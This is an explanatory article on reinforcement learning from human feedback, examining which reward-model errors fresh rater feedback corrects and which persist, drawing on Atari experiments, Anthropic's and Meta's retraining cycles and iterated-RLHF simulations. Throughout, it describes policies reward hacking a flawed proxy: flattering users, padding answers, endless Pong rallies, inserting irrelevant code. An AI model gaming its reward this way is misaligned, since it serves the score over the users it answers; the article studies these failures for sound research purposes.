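# Which errors in a learned reward can be fixed by fresh feedback, and which persist

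## How a learned reward goes wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. Developers use it, most famously in chatbots, where nobody can write a formula for a good result. People can usually tell a good answer from a bad one more easily than they can write a good one. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists this among the main reasons such judgements work so well as training data.

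During training, the system tries far more answers than people could read, and each one needs a score. So developers fit a second model, the *reward model*, to a limited set of human judgements and use it to score everything else. Its score is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people want. The proxy contains errors, so training the system to get high scores also pushes it towards answers whose scores are too high.

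Developers commonly try to correct a learned reward with a *refresh*, in which they collect judgements of the system's latest outputs and retrain the reward model on them. Some mistakes disappear after a single refresh, while others persist after any number of them, depending on how the mistake got into the reward.

### The training loop

The system being trained is the *policy*, which gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses. It starts as the *base policy*, usually a language model that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers. Training then repeats the following steps.

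1. The policy writes two or more responses to each of many prompts.
2. Raters pick the response they prefer. A rater may be a paid labeler, a user or an AI judge.
3. Developers fit the reward model to these comparisons, so that preferred responses get higher scores.
4. The policy writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. This repeats many thousands of times without any human reading the results.
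5. Raters compare responses from the new policy, and the loop goes back to step 3.

A developer can stop after step 4, but the reward model will then only ever be trained on answers that the base policy wrote. Developers who continue want *on-policy data*, meaning judgements of what the current policy writes. Models phrase things differently, and Lambert reports that comparisons from a closely related model work better in training than comparisons from a pool of unrelated ones. When developers buy comparisons, vendors deliver them in weekly batches, typically over six weeks, and the buyer spends the early weeks mostly on calibration.

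Human judgements are noisy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports that human raters typically agree 60 to 75% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning comparisons into scores. Each response has a hidden score r, and the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

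P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. To fit the reward model, developers search for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. Because the formula uses only differences between scores, the comparisons can't determine the scores' absolute level. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) points out that adding five points to every answer to a given prompt would change no prediction. This particular gap is harmless, since the policy only has to choose among answers to the same prompt.

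The policy does not train on the score alone. Developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the base policy, which they measure by *KL divergence*: the logarithm of the new probability over the base probability, averaged over the new policy's responses, in units called nats. The quantity to maximise is the average reward minus the KL divergence divided by the *optimisation pressure*, a number that sets how strongly training pushes towards high reward. This problem has an exact solution:

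new probability = base probability × exp(pressure × reward) / Z

Here Z is the sum of base probability × exp(pressure × reward) over all possible responses to the prompt, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Real training only approximates this solution, but the formula shows how an error in the reward affects the policy. Z cancels in the ratio of any two responses' probabilities, so training multiplies that ratio by exp(pressure × difference in reward). An error in the difference therefore changes the ratio exponentially. For this reason, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that errors which look minor when developers fit the reward can become large once the policy trains on it.

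The KL penalty limits the damage by keeping the policy near the kind of answers that raters have judged. But as *Controllable AI* (2026) notes in passing, the penalty only limits drift and does not correct a stale or exploitable reward. Past some point, answer quality falls while the score keeps rising. This is called *overoptimisation*, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured its course in a simulation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

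Lambert distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An overoptimised policy scores higher even on new prompts, but the score is a flawed measure of how good its answers are.

### Two gaps and a set of rules

Imagine that the same raters could give unlimited labels, with every possible answer compared as often as anyone liked, and that a reward model flexible enough to match any pattern learned from all of them. That imaginary reward splits the proxy's error in two:

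fitted reward − what people want = (fitted reward − unlimited-label reward) + (unlimited-label reward − what people want)

The first bracket is the *fitting error* and the second is the *target error*. Gao and colleagues make much the same distinction. Their simulation uses a large reward model as the true objective, so its labels are correct by construction. They list the possible mismatch between real labels and what people intend as their main limitation.

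The fitting error has several sources. One is *label noise*, random mistakes in the judgements, which would average out with unlimited labels. Another is *extrapolation error*, the reward model's mistakes on responses unlike those it was fitted to. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes how this error grows during training, as the policy moves away from its starting point and the reward model has to extrapolate more and interpolate less. A third source is inflexibility, because a reward model computes every score from one shared set of parameters, so a change that improves one score disturbs others. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that a linear reward model can rank two answers in the wrong order even when every rater agrees on the order and the model was fitted to all their comparisons.

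The target error contains *rater bias*, a consistent gap between what raters reward and what people want. Lambert's examples include flattery, long-windedness and certain formatting habits. He adds that the labeling instructions often don't mention a preference for flattery. Bias can also vary within one person. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers judgements that shift systematically with the rater's state during the work. Collecting more labels does not fix rater bias. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) states that, for noisy rewards in general, averaging over more samples reduces the variance but leaves systematic bias unchanged.

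When raters disagree among themselves, the reward learned from unlimited labels depends on which answers they compared. Halpern and colleagues set out the theorem that, with unlimited comparisons and a separate score fitted to each answer, Bradley-Terry fitting ranks answers by their *Borda score*, the chance that a random rater prefers the answer to another drawn at random from the sample. Suppose 55% of raters prefer answer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 90% prefer B to C. If 80% of the sampled answers are C, and A and B make up 10% each, B ranks first with a Borda score of 0.82, against 0.59 for A (comparing an answer with a copy of itself counts as half a win). If the raters' preferences stay the same but C drops to 10% and A and B rise to 45% each, A ranks first, by 0.53 to 0.52.

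The rules that turn judgements into rewards can also introduce error, even if the raters are faultless. Many developers reduce the votes on each pair to the majority's choice before fitting. This replaces the Borda ranking with the Copeland ranking, which counts how many head-to-head majority contests an answer wins. A beats both B and C by majority, so A comes first under this rule whatever the sample looked like. Another common rule discards strength of preference. In Lambert's example, raters use an eight-point scale from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, and the developers keep only which answer the rater preferred.

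The rule for combining several rewards can also be at fault. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users to an extreme degree. By Lambert's account, a signal that OpenAI had added outweighed the primary rewards. For tasks with checkable answers, *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes a wrong reference answer from a faulty checking function. One checker it tests looks only at format, so it rewards any answer in the required box, correct or not.

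Even unlimited labels would pass through the same rules, so strictly speaking this damage is part of the target error. It deserves separate treatment because fixing it requires changing the rule, and better raters would not help.

### What a refresh can reach

A refresh uses the same kind of rater and the same rules as before. The only change is that the raters judge answers from the current policy. This directly addresses the fitting error, because the reward model no longer has to extrapolate to answers like those in the new batch.

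Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, work out how much fresh feedback can help. They analyse an algorithm that repeatedly samples answers from the current policy, obtains comparisons between them, and updates the policy on those comparisons without a separate reward model. Each update brings the policy closer to the target, so the next batch contains more of the answers that matter and its labels are more informative.

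Collecting feedback in fresh batches can reduce the number of comparisons a learner needs. Let C measure how poorly a policy far from the target policy covers the answers the target would give. A learner that only compares the base policy's answers needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons to reduce its error to ε. With fresh batches, it needs roughly C ln(1/ε) comparisons, plus a separate term in 1/ε² that does not depend on C. For an error of 0.01, ignoring constants, C is multiplied by about 5 instead of 10,000.

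The proof assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, a simple class of policies, and raters whose choices follow the true preferences. Kim and colleagues note that if the last assumption fails, the policy converges to the raters' preferences instead. Convergence is presumably just as fast in that case.

So a refresh doesn't directly change the target error. It does change which answers get compared, and in the case of A and B above, that was enough to reverse a ranking. But nothing about a refresh makes such a reversal tend towards what people want. Bringing in different raters or rewriting their instructions at the same time can reduce the target error, but that reduction comes from the new raters or instructions.

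Textbook advice follows the same division. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists common errors in preference data with their remedies. It recommends iterative data collection and adversarial prompts for a policy that produces unusual outputs. It recommends evaluation that controls for length for raters who find longer answers more helpful, and fact-checking and expert labels for raters who are fooled by fluent wrong answers.

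Even the fitting error shrinks only for the kinds of prompts and answers that the new samples cover. Developers usually check a reward model by holding back some comparisons and counting how many it predicts correctly. They can miss the remaining error this way because the held-back comparisons involve the same sort of answers as the training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a reward model can be highly accurate on these comparisons and still fail systematically on a subgroup of prompts.

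### A worked example: answer length

Gao and colleagues illustrate extrapolation error with answer length, and add that they had seen trained policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better. An example with invented numbers shows the mechanism, using scores instead of comparisons to keep the arithmetic short.

Suppose the training answers run from 100 to 300 words, and raters' scores rise steadily from 1 at 100 words to 3 at 300. Longer answers in this range are better because they leave less out. A straight line fits these scores perfectly, but it predicts a score of 10 at 1,000 words. Raters would actually give their highest score, 4, to 400-word answers, and their scores would then fall steadily to 1 at 1,000 words as padding builds up, but the training data contain no answers long enough to show this.

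The learned reward predicts a score seven points higher for a 1,000-word answer than for a 300-word one. Training the policy at a pressure of 1 therefore multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by exp(7), or about 1,100. If the base policy wrote one 1,000-word answer for every 1,100 of 300 words, the trained policy writes equal numbers of each. Training on the raters' real scores would have made the long answers seven times rarer.

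In the refresh, raters compare new answers from the policy. Many of these are now 1,000 words long, so raters see them next to shorter ones. The old reward model predicts that a 1,000-word answer beats a 300-word answer 99.9% of the time, but raters prefer it 12% of the time. One round of labels is enough to expose an error that large.

Suppose the reward model is flexible enough to fit every point in its training data exactly, and that it fills in the lengths between those points with straight lines.

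| Length in words | Raters' score | Prediction before the refresh | Prediction after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 200 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 300 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 400 | 4 | 4 | 2.7 |
| 600 | 3 | 6 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 1 |

The prediction at 1,000 words is now right, but the prediction at 400 words, where the old line happened to be correct, is worse because no fresh sample fell there. The refreshed model predicts that 300 words is the best length, so a policy trained on it will settle on answers that raters score one point below the ones they would have liked most. The next refresh will correct the error if some of that policy's answers stray to 400 words, but not if they all cluster tightly around 300.

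A less flexible reward model, one that can only fit a straight line, does even worse. If it were refitted with equal weight on answers of 100, 200, 300 and 1,000 words, the line would slope slightly downwards, so the model would favour answers of 100 words, which raters score at 1. More labels at those four lengths would not change that.

Fresh feedback does not correct a learned reward for flattery when the raters themselves favor it. Suppose raters add one point to any answer that flatters the user, whatever its length or content, and that people would be better served without the flattery. The reward model learns the extra point from the first batch. It predicts that a flattering version of an answer beats the plain version 73% of the time, and raters choose the flattering version at that rate in every batch, so there is no prediction error for a refresh to correct. Meanwhile, training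 multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(pressure × 1), and the result is an improvement when judged by the raters' own choices.

*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) proves that comparison data cannot identify a bias that all raters share. In its model, each rater adds a personal bonus for some attribute of a response. If enough raters have judged the same pairs, their votes can be used to work out how their bonuses differ, but not the average bonus. This is because lowering every rater's bonus by a point and adding a point to the attribute's true worth leaves the probability of every vote unchanged.

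To see the effect in training, Ferrara and colleagues ended each response in a set of comparisons with a signature whose first name signalled gender and race, and simulated sixty raters who on average favoured certain names. The policy began with balanced signatures, but after ordinary training on the raters' votes it used the favoured kind with probability 0.96. Their method removed 81 to 95% of that shift, but developers had to name the attribute in advance and decide how often it should appear, which they could not learn from the votes.

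## Regular retraining, from Atari agents to chat assistants

### Atari games and simulated robots

Researchers were updating learned rewards with new feedback before they used RLHF on chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without letting them see the score. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, watched pairs of video clips one to two seconds long, and picked the clip in which the agent did better. Each choice took three to five seconds on average. Each robot task used 700 human comparisons and each Atari game used 5,500, which took between half an hour and five hours of human time per task. The contractors judged less than 1% of what the agent did.

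This set-up refreshed the reward model continuously. While the policy trained on the predicted reward, contractors compared clips of its play, and the reward model trained on all the comparisons so far. Comparisons came quickly at first and then more slowly, so that the agent had a usable reward early on and some comparisons were left for situations it reached only later.

Christiano and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time to see which mattered. In one version, they collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training. In these tests, a program replaced the human raters and always preferred the clip that earned more in the real game. The labels therefore contained no mistakes, and any error in the learned reward was fitting error.

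The version with only early data did poorly. In Pong, where a player scores when the opponent misses the ball, some of its agents avoided losing points but did not score any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves.

Christiano and colleagues explain that the reward model had learned only part of the true reward, because the situations an agent encounters change as it trains. The first clips came from an untrained agent moving at random. Such an agent constantly misses the ball and seldom wins a point, so the reward model presumably learned much more about missing than about scoring from its clips.

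Fresh comparisons prevent this because the clips show how the agent currently plays. Once it can return the ball, some of its rallies end in a point won, and a rater who sees one of these next to an ordinary rally will prefer it. But this works only if the new clips are collected while the agent's play still varies. If it has already settled into endless rallies, every new clip shows the same rally, and raters can't express a preference for scoring by comparing two of them. With comparisons collected throughout training, 3,300 labels from the program were enough for the Pong agent to match or come close to one trained on the real score.

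Human raters were somewhat less efficient than the program. On most of the games, their labels often did only as well as 40% fewer labels from the program. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this may be due to human error, inconsistency between contractors, and the contractors' uneven pace of work, which could bunch the labels on whatever the agent was doing at the time.

### Anthropic's weekly cycle

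The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists Anthropic's 2022 assistant among the early cases of repeated retraining with language models. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had raters hold open-ended conversations with the assistant. At each turn, the raters saw two responses and chose the more helpful one.

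The helpfulness data came in three stages. The first 44,000 comparisons covered answers from the base policy. For the next 52,000, the model usually wrote 16 answers to each message, and raters saw only those that an early reward model scored highest. The last 22,000 came from policies trained by reinforcement learning, which Anthropic replaced roughly once a week for about five weeks. In each cycle, the researchers added the new comparisons to the old ones, trained a new reward model on the mixture, and trained a new policy against it. Reinforcement learning tends to narrow the range of answers a policy gives, so they gave raters several versions of the policy at once.

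Bai and colleagues did this because the reward model was unreliable at high scores. On ordinary answers it was well calibrated, meaning that answers it gave a 73% chance of winning a comparison won about 73% of the time. They believed it did worse at high scores because the base policy rarely produced answers that good, which left little data there.

They saw the problem in an experiment that needed no new labels. They split their comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a policy against one of the models. Both models gave the policy's answers similar scores until it had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher scores than the other, which is a sign of overoptimisation. The true gap may have been larger, because two models fitted to the same kind of data can share mistakes.

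The policies from the weekly cycle clearly beat those trained on the earlier data alone, but they had also trained on about 20% more comparisons and with better settings. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a fairer test with two data sets of equal size, one containing the 44,000 first-stage comparisons and the other about 15,000 from each of the three stages. With all other settings the same, raters clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

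So the gain did not come from having more labels. But the test can't isolate the effect of the weekly cycle, because a third of the mixture came from the second stage, where the model only picked the best of several answers. The pool of raters also changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues think the raters' quality probably improved. Later simulations hold the rater fixed and vary only the number of rounds.

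Some error remained after the five weeks. The final reward model predicted raters' choices correctly 74% of the time on first-stage comparisons, 70% on second-stage ones and 67% on the weekly ones, even though it had trained on data from all three. Bai and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of telling good answers apart. The model also predicted larger improvements during training than raters reported. Much of that gap arose because the two were measured differently. The predictions were for single replies added to conversations that other models had written, while raters held whole conversations with the new policies.

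Weekly retraining could not fix two other faults. Raters often preferred responses with broken web links, and the same raters would have brought that preference to every new batch. The second fault came from the instructions for a separate task meant to make the assistant harmless. Raters tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the *more* harmful of two responses, which then became part of the conversation. The data therefore contained many examples of what to avoid but almost none of a skilful reply late in a difficult conversation. At one stage, policies trained on it told users who expressed any displeasure to seek therapy. More data of the same kind would not have supplied these skilful replies, so Bai and colleagues planned to ask raters for the best response instead. In the meantime, they trained on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, which partly solved the problem.

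### Llama 2

Meta scheduled retraining into the development of its Llama 2 chat model. According to *Llama 2* (2023), raters supplied more than a million comparisons in weekly batches, which Meta used to train five successive versions of the policy. The paper explains that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly once the policy changes, because of extrapolation error. Meta therefore collected comparisons of the latest version's answers before training the next one.

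Meta's researchers also scored the policies with a second reward model, trained on a wide range of public data, to check whether their own reward model was drifting away from human preferences. They saw no drift and suggested that the repeated updates might be preventing it. They did not report a version trained without updates, so this explanation remains a guess.

Meta's figures help explain why accuracy fell on Anthropic's later data. Meta's raters marked how much better the preferred answer was. On Meta's helpfulness data, the reward model picked the preferred answer 80.7% of the time when raters called it significantly better, but only 54.7% of the time when they called it negligibly better or were unsure. If a policy improves until most of its answers are good, more comparisons will be close, and each label will carry less information. Correcting errors in ranking these answers takes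 many more labels, even when all the labels are fresh.

Training only on the latest outputs can also make a model worse at some tasks. Up to the third version, Meta fine-tuned each policy on the best answers from the version just before it, and the third version was worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming poems. Later versions also trained on the best answers from all earlier rounds, which fixed the problem. The problem came from the policy's training data, but a reward model trained only on the newest comparisons could get worse in the same way. Both Anthropic and Meta kept their older comparisons when they retrained.

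### Practice in 2026

Regular retraining is now normal in commercial systems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends treating RLHF as an ongoing process in which developers keep updating the preference data, the reward models and the test prompts. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how Meta built 15 versions of the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After each release, trained annotators compared new responses and Meta retrained its reward models.

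Meta also took precautions that do not depend on fresh labels. It filtered out pairs of answers by how much they differed in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model would not learn to reward these features. It used one reward model to train the policy and added a second, of a different design, to evaluate the result. It changed the annotators' questions as new failures appeared. Because so much changed between versions, the improvement can't be credited to the fresh labels alone.

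Other developers don't retrain the reward model. Repeated rounds of human labeling are slow and expensive, and good reward models are free to download. *Rufus-Air* (2026) presents a training recipe that uses an open reward model unchanged, with no new labels, and adds a penalty for long answers.

Many recent systems score answers with a *rubric*, a written list of criteria that an AI judge checks. A fixed rubric also becomes less useful during training, because once every answer meets a criterion, that criterion no longer separates good answers from better ones. *RARE* (2026) replaces such criteria during training with checks on the differences that remain. A policy can also learn bad behaviour that no criterion covers. *DR Tulu* (2025) trained a system to write research reports and created new criteria by contrasting the policy's current answers with each other. When the policy began to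 put irrelevant Python code in its answers, a new criterion penalised the code, which became rarer than under a fixed rubric.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to an ordinary reward model in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained one policy to reply to patients as a counsellor and another to write short stories. Every five training steps, a language model read 32 of the policy's recent answers and could write a penalty for any bad habit that the reward model seemed to reward. A second language model then checked every answer against the list of penalties, and each match lowered the answer's score by half a point.

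Without the penalties, the counselling policy's reward kept rising while its score on an outside benchmark rose to 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. About 60% of its replies eventually began with "Okay". The story-writing policy eventually used the word "galactic" in almost every story, whatever the prompt. With the penalties, the counselling policy's benchmark score peaked at 3.92 and finished at 3.80.

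Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the counselling reward model. They added about 15,000 pairs to the original 30,000 or so, each comparing an answer that had one of the discovered habits with an answer that had none, and then trained a new policy. The benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing, but the new policy's bad habits were mostly different. The repair seems to have removed many of the errors it targeted but left others, which the new policy found. The reward model's accuracy on test comparisons did not reflect this, barely changing from 78.48% to 78.61%.

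This was a weaker remedy than a full refresh. Psychologists had supplied the original labels, but none judged the new pairs. The preferred answers were ones that triggered no penalty and that the old reward model already scored highly, so any mistake in those high scores carried over. Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model only once. Their result is evidence against relying on a single repair, but they did not test repeated repairs.

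### Updating a reward model on its own scores

In an ordinary refresh, a person or a separate AI judge rates the policy's new answers. Some recent methods use the new answers without new ratings, so the reward model gets information about what the policy now writes but not about how good it is.

Some methods fall in between because they reuse existing outside information. *ARCO* (2026) describes a model that scores the steps an agent takes in a long task. The model is updated on the agent's latest attempts, but its step scores must add up to the observed result of the task.

 

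In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) work with an AI judge that explains its choices. They grade each new explanation by its similarity to a critique that a person wrote of the same two answers. A second model learns to predict these grades, grades explanations where no human critique exists, and keeps training as the judge changes. The human critiques stay useful as long as the answers being compared remain the same.

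Other methods use no outside information about quality. The clearest example is SAVE, which Wang, Wu and colleagues built to find out whether a reward model can improve without new human labels or an outside judge (*The Flip Side of RLHF*, 2026). SAVE gives the reward model a second output, an *anchor*, which estimates the average score of the policy's answers to a prompt. Training then repeats four steps.

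1. The policy writes a group of answers to each prompt, and the reward model scores them.
2. SAVE labels answers that score above the anchor as good and those below it as bad. It drops answers that score close to the anchor, though it becomes less strict as training goes on.
3. The reward model trains on these labels, which pushes the scores of good answers up and those of bad answers down. The anchor moves to the group's new average.
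4. The policy trains on the updated scores.

Since every label comes from the reward model's score, SAVE can't directly correct the error when the model scores an answer on the wrong side of the anchor. In the earlier length example, the reward model gave 3 points to a 300-word answer and 10 to a padded 1,000-word answer, and the policy came to write both equally often. The anchor would settle at 6.5, and SAVE would label the padded answer good and the short one bad. Human raters would have exposed the mistake in one round. A learned preference for flattery would persist in the same way.

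The method can correct inconsistency. A reward model computes all its scores from shared parameters, so training on clear cases also changes its scores for doubtful ones. Suppose it reliably marks down a factual error in plain prose but often misses the same error in a polished answer. Training on the plain cases may strengthen its response to the error itself, which may also improve its scores for the polished answers. This works only if most of the confident scores are already right.

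Wang, Wu and colleagues prove that training the policy for reward also leads it towards answers that are harder for the reward model and therefore useful as training data. The proof assumes that the reward model's training loss responds to its true errors. In the length example, the reward model is badly wrong but so confident that its loss would be only about 0.06 with one answer of each length, compared with 1.39 for two answers that both score exactly at the anchor.

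The measured gains are small. SAVE raised a reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3%. Further training on existing preference data reached 76.4%, and SAVE with a frozen policy reached 76.5%, so more than half of the gain depended on the policy's changing answers. Replacing the learned anchor with the plain average of each group's scores lowered accuracy to 68.6%, well below the original 76.0%.

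The gains were also uneven. Accuracy rose by 2.3 points on a benchmark that tests whether a reward model is misled by style, but by only 0.2 on PPE Preference, which tests agreement with human preferences. When a different policy supplied the answers, accuracy on PPE Preference fell by 0.9 points. One would expect roughly this pattern from a method that makes a reward model more consistent without adding information about what people want.

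A new policy trained against the improved reward model did better than one trained against the original. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 54.24%, compared with 51.68%, and its win rate on Arena-Hard was 33.9%, compared with 30.2%. The policy had scored 31.9% on Arena-Hard before any reinforcement learning, so part of the gain there only reversed the drop caused by training against the original reward model. An AI judge scored both benchmarks, and the researchers did not ask people which answers they preferred.

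## Four rounds of retraining in a simulation

Anthropic and Meta changed several things at once between rounds. In a simulation, researchers can keep the rater the same and measure the true quality of the answers after every round, which would otherwise take a large number of human judgements.

### A model in place of the raters

Gao and colleagues developed the method in 2022. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as their *gold reward model* and treated its scores as the truth. They labeled pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They fitted smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then trained a policy against a proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores during training. Researchers usually choose a gold model much larger than the proxy. Coste and colleagues explain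 that this difference in size imitates how human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the base policy. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score follows this curve:

gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

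Here α sets how fast quality rises initially, and β sets how strongly overoptimisation pulls it down. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.5 for β, the gold score peaks at 1.36 after about 7 nats and returns to zero after 55. A similar curve describes *best-of-n*, in which the policy writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. Gao and colleagues fitted that curve on values of n up to 1,000 and used it to correctly predict the results up to 60,000.

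Larger proxies had a smaller β. More labels also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Using four times as many labels helped substantially, but training on the same labels four times instead of once made no difference.

Gao and colleagues trace the two coefficients, α and β, to different errors. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus an independent random error, and that the gold score and the error are normally distributed with equal variance. Picking answers with higher proxy scores then raises the expected gold score, but only half as much as the proxy score. This kind of error lowers α. They attribute β mostly to extrapolation error.

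They then used the formula to predict what refreshes would do. If k rounds each cover an equal share of the distance d, and the coefficients stay the same in every round, the total becomes:

gold score = d × (α − β × ln d + β × ln k)

Refreshing therefore adds β × d × ln k and does not change the α term. In the invented example, four rounds covering the same 55 nats would end at 5.1 instead of zero, because each round stops before its own peak. This result is optimistic because it assumes every new round offers as much room for improvement as the first. The formula also predicts diminishing returns. Going from two rounds to three adds 58% of the gain from going from one to two, and going from three to four adds 42% of it. Gao and colleagues left testing these assumptions to later work.

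### The design of the experiment

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the loop for four rounds. Each round has six steps.

1. The policy from the previous round writes two answers to each of 1,000 instructions. In the first round, this is the base policy.
2. The gold model labels which answer in each pair is better.
3. The researchers combine the new comparisons with those from earlier rounds, or discard the earlier ones.
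4. They fit a new reward model, always starting from the same small language model.
5. They decide whether to train against this reward model alone or to combine it with earlier ones.
6. They choose a starting policy and train it for 6,000 steps.

The first round is ordinary RLHF, so the experiment contains three refreshes. The policy has 410 million parameters, the reward models have 70 million or 160 million, and the gold model has 7 billion. The instructions come from AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for simulating human feedback. Every 300 steps, Wolf and colleagues scored the policy's answers to 2,000 held-out instructions. They ran most designs eight times with different random seeds, but they ran the design with the latest data, the latest reward model and a restart from the base policy only four times because computing time was short.

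These models are tiny by 2026 standards. One reason to think the results carry over to larger models is that Gao and colleagues found that the gold score peaked at almost the same distance for both policy sizes they compared.

The optimisation pressure was 10,000, so the penalty for moving 200 nats away from the starting policy was only 0.02 points of reward. This weak penalty makes the experiment a severe test of the reward model.

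Steps 3, 5 and 6 each involve a choice, and Wolf and colleagues compared the options by their results in the fourth round.

| Choice | Option | Result in the fourth round |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Latest 1,000 comparisons | No collapse, but the weakest of the three |
| Data | 1,000 comparisons sampled from all rounds | Slightly better |
| Data | All comparisons so far (4,000 by the end) | Best, especially between 50 and 200 nats |
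| Reward | Latest reward model | About as good as the combinations, at the smaller size |
| Reward | Average score, lowest score or averaged parameters of all reward models | Average and lowest score gain most from larger reward models |
| Starting policy | Base policy | Most robust |
| Starting policy | Interpolated between the last round's start and end | Improves each round but stays behind |
| Starting policy | Latest policy | Average gold score never above zero in rounds three and four |

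### Fresh labels and more labels

In the first round, the policy's true quality collapsed, and its gold score fell below zero beyond a distance of about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the base policy kept positive gold scores at that distance, however the researchers combined the data.

The design that used only the latest data gives the cleanest evidence for fresh labels. Its reward model in the fourth round had 1,000 comparisons from the same rater, as many as in the first round, and the policy started from the same place. The main difference was that a trained policy had written the answers, and this was enough to prevent the collapse. The evidence would be stronger with more than four runs.

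Keeping all the data worked better still, but by the fourth round this meant four times as many labels. Wolf and colleagues attribute the advantage to the larger data set. They did not test 4,000 comparisons of the base policy's answers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of fresher labels from the effect of more labels.

Kim and colleagues prove that a learner trained on only the latest batch converges fast if each batch exceeds a minimum size. That minimum grows when the starting policy covers the target poorly, and a thousand comparisons may be too few. Their result therefore need not conflict with the advantage of keeping all the data.

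The gains flattened after about three rounds for most designs, and some overoptimisation remained in all of them. A law for the effect of more labels alone predicts almost the same pattern, so the flattening doesn't show that fresh labels had stopped helping. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label between 600 and 300,000 pairs of answers, all from the base policy. The best gold score they could reach rose with the square root of the logarithm of the number of labelled pairs.

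Under that law, the third batch of 1,000 comparisons adds 56% as much as the second, and the fourth adds 39% as much. Gao and colleagues' formula for fresh labels gives 58% and 42%, so we can't tell from the flattening which of the two was running out. If the law for more labels applied here, repeating the gain from 1,000 to 4,000 comparisons would take about 18,000.

Combining reward models made little difference at the smaller size of 160 million parameters, where taking the average or the lowest score came close to the results of keeping all the data. Wolf and colleagues point out that Coste and colleagues had already found limited gains from averaging several reward models in a single round. Combining models also takes more compute, since every past reward model has to score every new answer.

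The collapse in the first round also depends on the training pressure. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained policies at a pressure of 200 against reward models that they never refreshed. Between 41% and 66% of the final gain in the proxy score had no matching gain in the gold score, but the gold score levelled off instead of collapsing. In a trial at a pressure of 1,000, the gold score fell by 0.067 standard deviations from its peak, compared with at most 0.007 at pressures of 100 and 20. The two experiments scale their rewards differently, so the pressures are only roughly comparable. Even so, a developer who trains at low pressure may never see the collapse that refreshes prevented here, while the unmatched part of the proxy score may still grow.

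### Why the starting policy matters

Retraining on fresh feedback repairs the reward model, but the policy may already have learned from the old one. Wolf and colleagues tested this with two designs, both of which sampled comparisons from all rounds. The policy improved every round when training restarted from the base policy, but when training continued from the latest policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered.

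They attribute the failure to a loss of variety. After long training, a policy gives nearly the same answer every time, and reinforcement learning can only make some of its answers more common than others. An accurate reward model helps little if the policy no longer writes better answers for it to reward. The Pong agents that settled into endless rallies had a similar problem.

Interpolation averages the policy's parameters from the start and end of the last round and begins the next round from the result. This undoes part of that round's training and keeps the rest. It led to steady improvement on average, but it could not recover runs that had overoptimised badly. Larger reward models helped, probably because they did less damage in the early rounds.

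Restarting also has a drawback, because the policy has to relearn everything in each round. Anthropic still restarted from the same policy each time in its 2022 cycle.

The formula of Gao and colleagues assumes a continuing policy, but the continuing policy's failure in this experiment does not refute it. They imagined dividing one training run into short rounds, with a refresh before the damage occurs, whereas Wolf and colleagues trained for the full 6,000 steps in every round. A continuing policy might do well if each round stopped early enough, but the experiment did not test this.

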